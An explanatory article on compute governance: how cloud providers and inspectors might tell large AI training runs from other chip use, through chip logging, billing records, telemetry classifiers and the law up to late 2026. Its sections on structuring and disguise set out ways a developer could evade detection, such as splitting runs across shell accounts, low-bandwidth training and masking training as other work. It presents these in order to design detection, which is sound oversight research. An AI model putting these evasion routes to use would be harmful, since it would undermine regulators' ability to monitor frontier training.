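# Workload classification: telling large AI training runs from other uses of computing power

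## What is workload classification, and why do rules on AI training need it?

Workload classification means working out what kind of job a set of AI chips is running without reading the customer's code or data. An AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's H100, specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, and a workload is particular software running on particular hardware. Classification relies on how many chips a customer rents and for how long, how much power the chips draw, how much of their memory is in use, and how much traffic passes between them. Researchers have proposed it as a way for cloud companies, regulators or treaty inspectors to find very large AI training runs.

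Rules on AI training need workload classification because the chips that train AI models also run chatbots, simulate the weather and render graphics. Several laws apply to a model only if its training took more than a set number of calculations. A compute provider (a company that rents out AI chips, usually as a cloud service) may see that a customer has kept ten thousand chips busy for three months and still not know whether one of these laws applies.

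### Training, inference and the size of a run

A neural network is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. In the forward pass of each step, the chips run a batch of examples through the network and measure how far its outputs are from the right answers. In the backward pass, they work back through the network to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. These values are called gradients. The chips then shift each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A large run makes thousands or millions of these updates over weeks or months.

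A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which each chip holds one piece of the weights, called a shard, and many chips compute each update together. At every step, the chips synchronise by exchanging gradients and intermediate results, and the fast ones wait for the slow ones. Large runs therefore happen in clusters, where very fast links (the interconnect) let many chips work on one job.

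Inference is running a trained model to produce outputs. It needs only the forward pass. The weights don't change and there are no gradients to exchange, so the links between chips can be much slower.

Laws measure the size of a training run in operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for every token, or word fragment, of training text, with two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. Chinchilla, the 2022 DeepMind model in Shavit's title, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ operations, close to Shavit's figure of 5.76 × 10²³.

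An H100 chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ a day. At that speed, 10,000 of them would need about 116 days to do 10²⁶ operations, a figure used in several American rules. Real runs take longer because the chips are idle part of the time.

When a student fine-tunes a small model on a single H100, the chip runs the same forward and backward passes as in a frontier training run, meaning one near the largest scale of its time. Knowing that a chip is training a model is therefore not enough to tell whether the run is large. That also requires compute accounting, which means adding up the operations across all the chips and months that went into the model.

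### Why oversight settled on training

The idea of governing AI through its hardware is older than the laws. Its standard statement is *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argued that computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms, the other ingredients of AI. Large clusters are hard to hide, and inspectors can count chips and operations. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, but nobody can take back an algorithm once it is published. Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips.

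Those are reasons to watch chips, and Shavit gives the reason to watch training in particular. Once a model exists, anyone who holds the weights can copy them without detection and run them on consumer graphics cards. Enforcing rules at that stage would mean policing people's own computers, which Shavit rejects on ethical grounds. Training a frontier model, by contrast, takes many specialised chips and leaves a physical footprint that is hard to miss.

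This argument holds only while the most dangerous models come from very large runs, and Shavit concedes that AI researchers disagree about whether this will remain true. Smaller models and fine-tuned copies can also do harm, and these rules do not cover them.

### Shavit's inspection scheme

Shavit's paper then proposes a way to check compliance when the chips' owner may be cheating, even if that owner is a government with its own hackers.

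The process begins on the chip, where firmware (low-level software that controls the chip) briefly pauses the work at random moments, copies the shard of weights from memory into storage, and records a hash, a short fingerprint of that exact copy. The moments must be random because otherwise the owner could swap in innocuous weights just before each one.

Meanwhile the developer keeps a record of every training run: the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights along the way. Training is close to deterministic, so only one such record should produce a given shard. Inspectors can then test whether the record would have produced the logged weights. If so, they can use it to determine how large the run was and whether it broke a rule. Shavit wants them to do this without seeing the developer's data or weights, and treats detecting faked records as an open technical problem.

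Finally, inspectors physically examine a random sample of the owner's chips, checking each chip's serial number and log and looking for signs of tampering. To do this, they need to know who owns which chips. Shavit thinks this is feasible because so few companies make the chips.

One snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it, so inspectors need to examine only enough chips to have a good chance of finding one. Shavit's formula for that number is:

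$$s \ge \frac{T_m}{T}\cdot\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}, \qquad q = \frac{H\,(1-e^{-f T_m})}{a\,T\,C}$$

- *s* is the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period
- *p* is the probability of catching the run that the inspectors want
- *q* is the chance that one random inspection turns up evidence
- *H* is the number of operations above which a run counts as large
- *a* is the number of operations one chip can do in a day
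- *T* is the length of the run in days
- *C* is the number of chips the owner has
- *f* is the average number of snapshots a chip logs per day
- *Tₘ* is the length of a monitoring period in days

In the formula, *H*/(*aT*) is the smallest number of chips that could perform *H* operations in *T* days, and dividing by *C* gives their share of the owner's stock. The bracket in the expression for *q* is the chance that a chip logged at least one snapshot during the period, and *q* is that chance multiplied by the share. The logarithms give the number of inspections needed to reduce the chance of missing every time to 1 − *p*, and the fraction *Tₘ*/*T* spreads that number over the periods of the run.

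Shavit projects that training a Chinchilla-style model with 280 billion weights would take 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer spreads the run over a year, it needs at least 314 H100s, or 0.31% of the chips of an owner with 100,000. If each chip logs an average of 0.1 snapshots a day, it has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a 30-day inspection period. Inspecting one chip therefore has just under a 0.3% chance of detecting the run. For a 90% chance of detection, inspectors need to make 771 inspections a year, or about 63 per period.

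That 90% chance accumulates over the whole year. In any single period, 63 inspections would find the run only about 17% of the time. The guarantee in Shavit's formula also covers only runs of at least twice the legal threshold, *H*. Snapshots from the first *H* operations can't prove a violation, because the developer could still have stopped at the limit, so the formula applies to the second *H* operations. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations can halve the *H* they use, but they will need more inspections.

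Larger runs take far fewer inspections to detect. With the same 100,000 chips, a run the size of GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ operations) would require about 24,300 inspections a year, and one of 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations would require only 60. Shavit also estimated that detecting runs of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips, so the estimate would need to be redone for any later stock.

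### The gap in the scheme

The chips in this scheme log a neural network's weights, but AI chips also do other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, that has no weights to log. Shavit wrote that there was "no straightforward way" to determine whether a chip was training a neural network or doing an unrelated job. Until somebody found a way, some chips would have to be exempt from logging, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the owner allowed inspectors to monitor.

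This is a serious gap in the worked case, where the run needs only 314 of the 100,000 chips. If inspectors exempt 1% of the chips for climate models, the owner has 1,000 unlogged chips, more than three times as many as the run needs. Part of Shavit's answer was that inspectors would use their leverage to get owners to enrol more of their chips over time.

The paper also sketches some technical answers. Compilers for other kinds of software could sign their output, so that a chip could be shown to be running something harmless. Or every chip could log snapshots of its memory and code, and inspectors could later work out which ones came from large training runs. Inference is the easy case, because it also leaves weights in memory for inspectors to check. Sorting the rest requires workload classification. Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that cloud providers do this from their own records,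 and several groups tested it in 2026 with measurements of real chips.

### What the law required in December 2026

In the United States, the 10²⁶-operation figure goes back to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers to report training runs above that size to the federal government. It also directed the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

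The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission and take steps to assess and reduce the risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which followed in December, kept the higher threshold of 10²⁶ operations to define a frontier model. Both laws place their main safety and reporting duties on large developers.

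All of these laws put the duty on the developer and count operations per model. A compute provider, however, sees jobs, and a single model may be trained in several jobs on several clouds.

American export controls also concern compute providers. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but from 2009 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security took the view that providing cloud computing capacity fell outside export controls. As Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains, a data centre could therefore offer remote use of chips to customers in countries where shipping the same chips would have needed a licence.

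The Remote Access Security Act is Congress's attempt to change this. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, it would let the government extend export controls to remote access to an item when its use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It had not become law by 12 November, when International Business Times' *Chinese AI Firms Rush to Secure Nvidia Computing Power Overseas* (2026) still described it as a bill that had passed the House.

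The Commerce Department's interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 750 H100s. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between sites.

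The agency's stated aim is to stop these companies from training advanced models. What triggers the licence, though, is capacity. Those 750 chips count the same whether they train a model or serve one, and nobody has to classify anything to count them. (Running flat out for a year, they could do about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is past the European line and a quarter of the American one.)

The licence requirement has one exception that depends on the job, which is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. Modern recommender systems are often neural networks that also need training, so telling exempt work from the rest requires classifying the workload. The agency's summary describes due diligence on who the customer is and who owns or controls it, but gives no method for checking what the chips are doing.

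So none of these laws requires compute providers to classify workloads. In June 2026, CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (2026) said that American cloud providers had no binding duty even to verify their customers or share that information with the government; the November rule has since added customer checks for the data centres it covers. A bill from the same month, the Cloud Security Act, would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. Reporting would be voluntary, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), and providers would still need a way to identify suspicious use.

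## How could a cloud provider recognise a large training run from records it already keeps?

A cloud provider must track how many chips each customer uses to bill them, and it monitors power and network traffic to find faults. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that such records are probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a very large model, and roughly how many operations the customer has used. They drew on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six cloud companies, but did not build a classifier.

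### What each kind of record shows

Heim and colleagues sort the records into five levels. A server, which they call a node, is a single computer that usually holds several AI chips.

| Record | What it shows | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity: name, address, payment card, IP address | Who is renting the chips | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing: type and number of chips, hours of use | The largest job the customer could have run | Yes | Hardly at all |
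| Cluster: power draw, traffic between servers | Whether the servers are working together, and how hard | Yes | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Server: how busy the chips and their memory are | The pattern of the work | Some do | Only by changing the job, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and data | What the job actually is | No | Unclear |

Billing records are the hardest to falsify, because a customer who wants 20,000 chips has to request that many. Information about the customer's identity is much less reliable. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes that cloud companies check their customers as banks do. A provider would verify a company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners, meaning the people who control it or own at least a quarter of it.

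These checks would apply only to customers who use more than a set number of operations. Providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into operations, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches 50% and 80% of the threshold. They expect that few of these customers would take a provider by surprise, because orders of this size cost tens of millions of dollars and usually go through a sales team.

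At the server level, counters on the chip can show which number format the calculations use. AI work tends to use low-precision numbers and most scientific simulation uses high-precision ones, so the counters could help distinguish a language model from a climate model. But providers rarely gather this much detail on one customer. If the customer rents a bare server and installs all the software, the provider may struggle to read these counters, although it still controls the network.

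The most direct sign of training would be changes to the model's weights in the chips' memory. These changes would be hard to hide, since efficient training depends on them, but providers had no way to observe them in 2024.

### What a frontier run should look like

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips and keep them about equally busy throughout, because every update repeats much the same calculation. The chips would exchange data in regular patterns that depend on how the developer divided the model among them. Little traffic would pass to or from the internet. By contrast, a chatbot's load rises and falls with its users' requests, which arrive over the internet.

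Some of these signs have become less reliable. By 2025 the leading clusters had more than 100,000 chips, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Traffic between servers is also less informative than it was, because the largest models now need fast links for inference too. The SGLang Team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a single model running on 12 linked servers with 96 H100s in total. DeepSeek's model consists partly of "experts", sub-networks that each handle only some of the tokens. According to the documentation for vLLM, a program for serving models, the experts sit on different chips and the software sends each token to the right one. A provider would have to look at the pattern of the traffic as well as its volume, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the patterns of training and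 inference may grow more alike.

### From signs to a procedure

Heim and colleagues sketch how a provider could put this into practice:

1. The provider lists the hardware set-ups it offers that could train a frontier model at a reasonable cost and speed. Most customers drop out here.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each set-up and records the telemetry, with a label for each job. Providers with similar hardware could pool their data.
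3. It uses this data to set thresholds by hand, or to train a classifier, and tests the result.
4. It checks the identity of each customer on the listed hardware, asks what the job is, and compares the answer with the classifier's result. If the two disagree or the classifier is unsure, staff investigate.

The declaration makes the classifier's task easier. Checking whether the telemetry fits one stated use is simpler than naming the use from scratch.

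The second step looks hardest. Very few frontier runs exist, so most labelled examples would have to be simulations or much smaller jobs. Classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy on such jobs by 2022, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) has since tested one on readings that Nvidia chips always make available. Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

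### Counting the operations

Compute accounting doesn't require the provider to know what the job is. The calculation is:

$$F = N \times s \times u \times t$$

- *F* is the number of operations
- *N* is the number of chips
- *s* is the peak speed of one chip, in operations per second
- *u* is utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach
- *t* is the time in seconds

Billing records supply everything except *u*, which the provider can assume or, if it can measure how busy the chips were, base on that measurement.

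A training run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 34% utilisation needs about 38,000 H100 chips. NVIDIA lists the H100's speed for 16-bit numbers as 1,979 trillion operations a second, but that figure assumes "sparsity", a mode that skips some of the zeros in a network. Without sparsity the speed is half as high, according to a footnote in an early NVIDIA datasheet (2024). At about 989 trillion operations a second and 34% utilisation, one chip does 2.6 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days.

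Heim and colleagues estimate around 60,000 chips for the same case. They don't give the chip speed they assumed, but their estimate implies about 630 trillion operations a second each, well below the H100's rating. The slower PCIe version of the H100 doesn't explain the difference. NVIDIA lists that chip at 1,513 trillion with sparsity, or about 756 trillion without, which gives 50,000 chips. The error would matter because a provider that looked only for customers with 60,000 H100s would miss a run that needed 38,000.

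The number format can matter even more. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the same H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers. A developer who could train entirely in 8-bit at the same utilisation would need only about 19,000 chips.

The total is only an upper bound on the size of any single job. A customer with 38,000 chips could reach the same total over the 90 days by doing one large run, doing fifty small ones or serving a chatbot. Even a company building just one model uses some of its computing power for trial runs. Egan and Heim say total use could be two to four times what the training itself takes, so a customer who has used 10²⁶ operations may have used only 2.5 × 10²⁵ of them to train the model.

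The bound also fails if the provider assumes too low a utilisation. At 45% instead of 34%, the same 38,000 chips would do 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. A cautious provider would assume 100% utilisation and rule out any customer still below the legal threshold, since that customer can't have crossed it on that provider's chips.

### A rule with three thresholds

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, turned these ideas into an explicit rule. If the customer declares a job to be training, the rule accepts that. Otherwise it compares three figures with thresholds:

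- *C*, the total number of operations. Where the law sets its line at 10²⁶, they suggest 10²⁴, so that the rule also catches pieces of a larger run.
- *R*, the number of operations per second. They would set it so low that a frontier model would take three to four years to train. For a run of 10²⁶ operations that means about 10¹⁸ a second, or some 3,000 H100s at 34% utilisation.
- *B*, the bandwidth between servers. They say only that it should match the best links between AI chips.

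A job that reaches all three gets the label "training". One that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and one that reaches none is "non-training".

Suppose a customer rents 16,000 H100s with top-speed links for 60 days and declares the job as weather forecasting. At 34% utilisation, the chips do 5.4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 2.8 × 10²⁵ in total. The job meets all three thresholds, so the rule labels it "training" despite the customer's declaration.

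Suppose a drug company simulates molecules on 500 H100s for 90 days, over an ordinary network. The total is 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just above *C*. The speed is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, well below *R*, and the links are too slow for *B*. The label is "potentially training".

The labels can mislead if read literally. A student's fine-tuning job on one server is labelled "non-training" because it is too small to matter. A one-hour job on two servers is labelled "potentially training" if the link between them is fast enough, because meeting one threshold is enough.

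### Catching a run that has been split up

AI developers could hide a large training run by splitting it into smaller parts. They could save a half-trained model and continue training it under another account, or use several clouds at once. Some bank customers have done the same with cash. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and some customers responded by breaking large sums into smaller ones, which is called structuring. Egan and Heim recount that banks largely ignored the reporting rule until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to many more reports and more evasion.

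Seferis and Fist's answer is a second algorithm that checks each customer separately. Among the jobs that might be training, it adds up those that ran one after another, and those that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data. It then tries combinations of the two. An inspector reviews the customer if any total reaches the legal threshold or any combined speed reaches *R*.

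A developer could split the 90-day run on 38,000 H100s into five 18-day jobs, each on a different cloud. Each job would use 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the American threshold. If the providers pooled their records, the total would reveal the run. But each job would also run at 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 13 times *R*, so the first provider could flag it without the others' records.

To stay below *R*, the developer could use fewer than 3,000 chips and wait more than three years. Seferis and Fist count that delay as a success because they assume developers want a new model within 18 months. The developer could also spread the chips over 13 or more accounts and run them in parallel. No single account would then reach *R*, so the provider would have to connect the accounts to recognise the run.

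The method is weakest here because it starts from the customer's identity, the record that customers can most easily falsify. Thirteen shell companies would look like thirteen customers unless somebody traced their owners. Network traffic might still expose them, since a normal training run has little reason to exchange data with another data centre at regular intervals.

Providers would also have to share information about their customers. Seferis and Fist suggest that providers report large jobs to each other or to a central body, using code numbers instead of names. Egan and Heim warn that American antitrust law may restrict such exchanges between competitors, although regulators have accepted them for cybersecurity threats. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

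Heim and colleagues are not very worried about structuring, where a developer splits a training run across providers to keep each part below the threshold. They argue that a new generation of models typically needs about ten times as many operations as the last, so if the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it. That holds for a run ten times over the threshold, but a run only 50% over could be split between two providers.

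All of this assumes the provider has no stake in the run. Epoch AI reports that cloud partners own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. But some of those partners have invested in the developers, and Google and Meta train models in their own data centres. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes or direct inspections by the regulator.

### Can a customer disguise the job?

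Seferis and Fist argue that customers can disguise a training run only by adding activity. A customer can generate fake internet traffic to make training look like a chatbot, but the training still needs the same operations, speed and bandwidth, so it stays above the thresholds.

The argument holds up well for operations and speed. Heim and colleagues mention disguises that reduce activity, such as leaving chips partly idle, but idle chips still appear on the bill and slow the run down. An unusual number format is more of a problem, because a provider that assumes 16-bit speeds would undercount the operations in an 8-bit run by up to half.

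The argument is weaker for bandwidth. Some training methods exchange data much less often, and Seferis and Fist cite experiments on small models that cut the traffic about 500-fold. A single large job of this kind would still pass the other two thresholds and be labelled "potentially training". But jobs running in parallel under separate accounts could escape detection, because the second algorithm adds them up only if they exchange enough data. Seferis and Fist acknowledge this as the only case in which their method fails.

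The rule can also mislabel honest customers. A company might run a chatbot on 5,000 H100s for a year, with fast links between servers because its model is spread over many of them. At 34% utilisation, this comes to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 5.3 × 10²⁵ over the year. The service passes all three thresholds, so the rule labels it "training" even though the model's weights never change.

Daily swings in load and traffic from users might reveal that a workload is a chatbot, but the rule doesn't consider them, and a customer could imitate them. The rule therefore selects cases for inspection, and someone else has to find out whether they are training. Seferis and Fist accept false alarms in order to miss fewer runs, and expect them to be manageable because few companies can afford to work at this scale. That expectation is doubtful if *R* is equivalent to 3,000 H100s, because a single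 cluster of 100,000 could hold more than thirty customers of that size.

### What providers may look at

Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer their cloud customers encryption and "confidential computing", which protects data even while chips are processing it. Amazon's terms bar it from looking at customers' content without consent unless the law requires it, and Microsoft's staff have no access by default. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, examines whether the US government could make providers monitor their customers despite these protections.

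The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. It applies to a private company only when the company acts as the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller* (2020), a federal appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it chose to scan users' files for images of child sexual abuse, even though the law required it to report any it found.

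Lu argues that the Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule would have been safe for the same reason, because it asked providers to report only the training runs they knew about. A duty to classify workloads would go further by requiring providers to look for them. That duty would probably have to rest on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else.

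In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied that doctrine to the numbers a person dials, which the telephone company records for its own purposes. The Court distinguished those numbers from the conversation itself. By analogy, Lu expects the Fourth Amendment to protect encrypted content but not usage metrics such as chip-hours. Courts have not settled how much privacy people can expect for data in the cloud, and they disagree about whether accepting a provider's terms of service counts as consent.

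On this reasoning, billing records are the safest basis for a legal duty. The law is less clear about detailed readings from each chip. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court protected records of a mobile phone's location, although the phone company already held them, partly because they reveal so much about a person's life. Heim and colleagues concede that some telemetry could expose details of a customer's data. A customer could argue that such readings are closer to the location records in *Carpenter* than to a list of dialled numbers, especially if the provider began collecting them only because the law required it.

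## How accurately can measurements of a chip tell training from other work?

Detailed readings from each chip are harder to justify legally than billing records, so it matters how much they improve classification. Researchers first studied them to help supercomputer centres run more efficiently. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published records of 3,430 jobs on an MIT cluster in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, labelling each job with the neural-network design it was training, out of 26. Their best classifier used 60 seconds of readings such as power draw, temperature and memory use, and identified the right design 93% of the time. When the readings came from the first minute of a job, the best accuracy was only 83%, perhaps because most programs start by loading data in much the same way.

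That is good accuracy for a choice among 26 options, and it shows that different programs leave recognisable patterns in a chip's readings. But every job in the set was a training run, so the result doesn't show whether those patterns separate training from inference. Two studies tested that in 2026.

### The physical traces of training

The backward pass, which inference lacks, accounts for roughly two-thirds of the arithmetic in training. The chip then updates the weights, mostly by moving numbers in and out of memory. The arithmetic units have less to do during this step, so power drops briefly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the update made training stand out most in recordings of a chip's electric current.

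The regular exchange of gradients between chips also leaves a trace, in bursts of network traffic and pauses in computing. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, use published estimates that this cycle repeats about once a second and that power falls by around 30% during each exchange. Power varies much less on a single chip, which has no others to wait for. They found a variation of only a few watts on one A100 drawing about 370 watts.

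Some inference looks like training. A language model first processes the whole prompt at once, a step called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time. Prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, much as training does, while generation leaves them waiting for data from memory.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100 and calculated how many operations each performed per byte of data fetched from memory. For 101 of them, or 35%, this ratio was within the range for training. A classifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

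### Nvidia's built-in readings

Rahman and Tajdari used nine readings that Nvidia's management software provides on all its recent GPUs. The readings cover how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. The software took them once a second without slowing the job.

The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop's RTX 4050 to the B200, a data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, including some on language models with 70 billion weights. The researchers had disguised 421 of the training runs as other work. Another 352 runs were inference, and the remaining 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video processing and idle chips.

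They divided the recordings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, which combines the votes of 400 decision trees, then labelled each window as training or not. They tested it on runs left out of its training data.

| Measure | Result | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows with the right label |
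| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows that the classifier caught |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of non-training windows that it labelled as training |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of windows labelled as training that really were |

Windows of only five seconds gave almost the same accuracy.

The classifier also worked on GPU models that were missing from its training data. When the researchers left out all the data from one GPU model and tested on that model, accuracy was at least 99.4% for each of the nine. This test was made easier by the fact that many of the same programs had also run on the other eight. When the researchers left out a whole program instead, accuracy on ordinary work averaged 97.6%. Variety in the training data mattered a good deal, since classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often got fewer than half the windows right on data-centre chips.

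Counters inside the chip that track individual calculations give more detailed readings, but according to Rahman and Tajdari, collecting them makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, which rules out continuous monitoring. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses these counters. Its published code (sept-usc, *Wave*) checks the size of a model during inference, for example to confirm that a cloud service is running a model as large as it claims, and doesn't try to detect training.

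### A probe on the power cable

Readings from a chip's built-in sensors reach the monitor through software, which the chip's owner could alter. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200 chip. The probe took about ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

Of the 930 ordinary recordings, 170 were of inference and 510 of training, using 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion weights. The other 250 covered 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. One random forest separated AI from other work, and a second separated training from inference. Both relied mainly on how fast the current fluctuated and did not use its absolute size.

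The classifier correctly labelled 97% of recordings as training, inference or non-AI when tested on language models left out of its training data. Labelling every recording "training" would have been right 55% of the time. Accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 readings a second, so the classifier needed far less detail than the probe collected.

However, the inference recordings only captured the model reading prompts, not generating text, so the 97% doesn't show how the classifier would perform on a working chatbot.

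Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried two versions of the published classifier on new recordings of a much smaller model, also running on an H200. The version that had learned from disguised training labelled every window of prompt-reading, a very ordinary kind of AI work, as training. The version that had learned only from ordinary work made this mistake in 2.4% of windows, but completely missed one of three hidden training runs. The two teams' equipment and statistics differed somewhat, which may explain part of the failure, but a provider's equipment would differ too.

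Kimpson also tested the narrower question of whether the chip was doing the work its operator had declared. The method records the declared work on that chip in advance and flags anything that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is still very uncertain. An alarm also indicates only undeclared work, which may not be training. The method flagged undeclared non-AI jobs almost continuously, and it flagged all prompt-reading when Kimpson left that out of the advance recordings.

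Timing can reveal something about a chip's work even without trusted readings or a probe. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, send the chip a puzzle and time the answer, which takes longer if the chip is busy with something else. In their tests on a T4, an older and smaller GPU, running a language model with 7 billion weights delayed the answers more than running one with about 1 billion. This method could reveal that a chip is busy when its owner claims it is idle, but it can't show whether the chip is training a model or running one.

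### What a 3% false-positive rate means for a provider

Suppose a provider has 1,020 large jobs, of which 20 are training runs. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates held for whole jobs, the classifier would flag 19 or all 20 of the training runs. It would also flag about 31 (3.06%) of the other 1,000 jobs. About 39% of the flagged jobs (20 of 51) would then be training runs.

The study's 97.4% precision looks much better because 62% of its runs were training, and precision falls when training is rare, even if the classifier is just as good. At the 5% error rate that worried Heim and colleagues, the provider would have 50 false alarms. Even 31 false alarms may be acceptable only if each leads to nothing worse than a phone call to the customer.

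The example also applies a rate measured on 30-second windows to whole jobs. A month-long job contains 86,400 such windows. If errors were scattered at random, about 2,600 windows of a job that isn't training would look like training, and the provider could ignore them because the other 97% would not. If the errors came from a few kinds of work that always look like training, more monitoring wouldn't help, and the provider would keep flagging the same customers. Kimpson's result with prompt-reading suggests that at least some errors come from such work.

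A provider could reduce false alarms by raising the probability required to flag a job as training, but it would then miss more training. It would also need to measure the error rate on its own customers' jobs. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their tests didn't include inference for many users at once, as in a commercial chatbot.

### Can energy use reveal training?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that developers can't hide the energy that training uses, though they might learn to disguise other signs of it. Training requires a backward pass, which brings the computation per token to about three times that of inference. Rahman and Tajdari therefore expect training to use about three times as much energy per token.

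A power monitor measures how many watts a chip draws, not how many tokens it processes, so training and inference can be hard to tell apart. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token for training and two for inference, a chip doing 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second could train a model with 70 billion weights on 1,000 tokens a second, or use the model to process 3,000 tokens of users' prompts a second. The chip would do the same amount of arithmetic either way, and its average power could be much the same.

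The threefold difference becomes useful if the monitor has a trustworthy token count. If a customer claimed to be reading 1,000 tokens a second on that chip, two-thirds of the computation would be unexplained. Without such a count, an energy measurement mainly shows the most computing that could have taken place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power reading allows. Kimpson notes that this limit becomes much tighter when an inspector can re-run the declared work.

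Power readings still help with classification. Rahman and Tajdari found that statistics based on total energy helped against some disguises, and they cite data from Microsoft's cloud in which inference used less power than training. But those are differences between typical jobs, and a busy inference job can draw as much power as a training run. To separate training from inference, the version of their classifier intended for real use discards the absolute levels of power and memory and relies on the pattern over time.

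### How often classifiers catch disguised training

Both teams also disguised training as other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds and retrained the classifier after each round. Gargiulo and Kulp tested four disguises in 680 further recordings. In both studies, the results depended heavily on the data the classifier had learned from.

| Training data for the classifier | Rahman and Tajdari: detection rate | Gargiulo and Kulp: detection rate |
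|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work only | 0–100%, depending on the disguise | 30–74% for the hardest disguise, 74–100% for the others |
| Ordinary work and other disguises | 43–100%, depending on the disguise | 48–88% for the hardest, at least 99% for the others |
| Examples of the same disguise | 100% | 86–100% for the hardest, 100% for the others |

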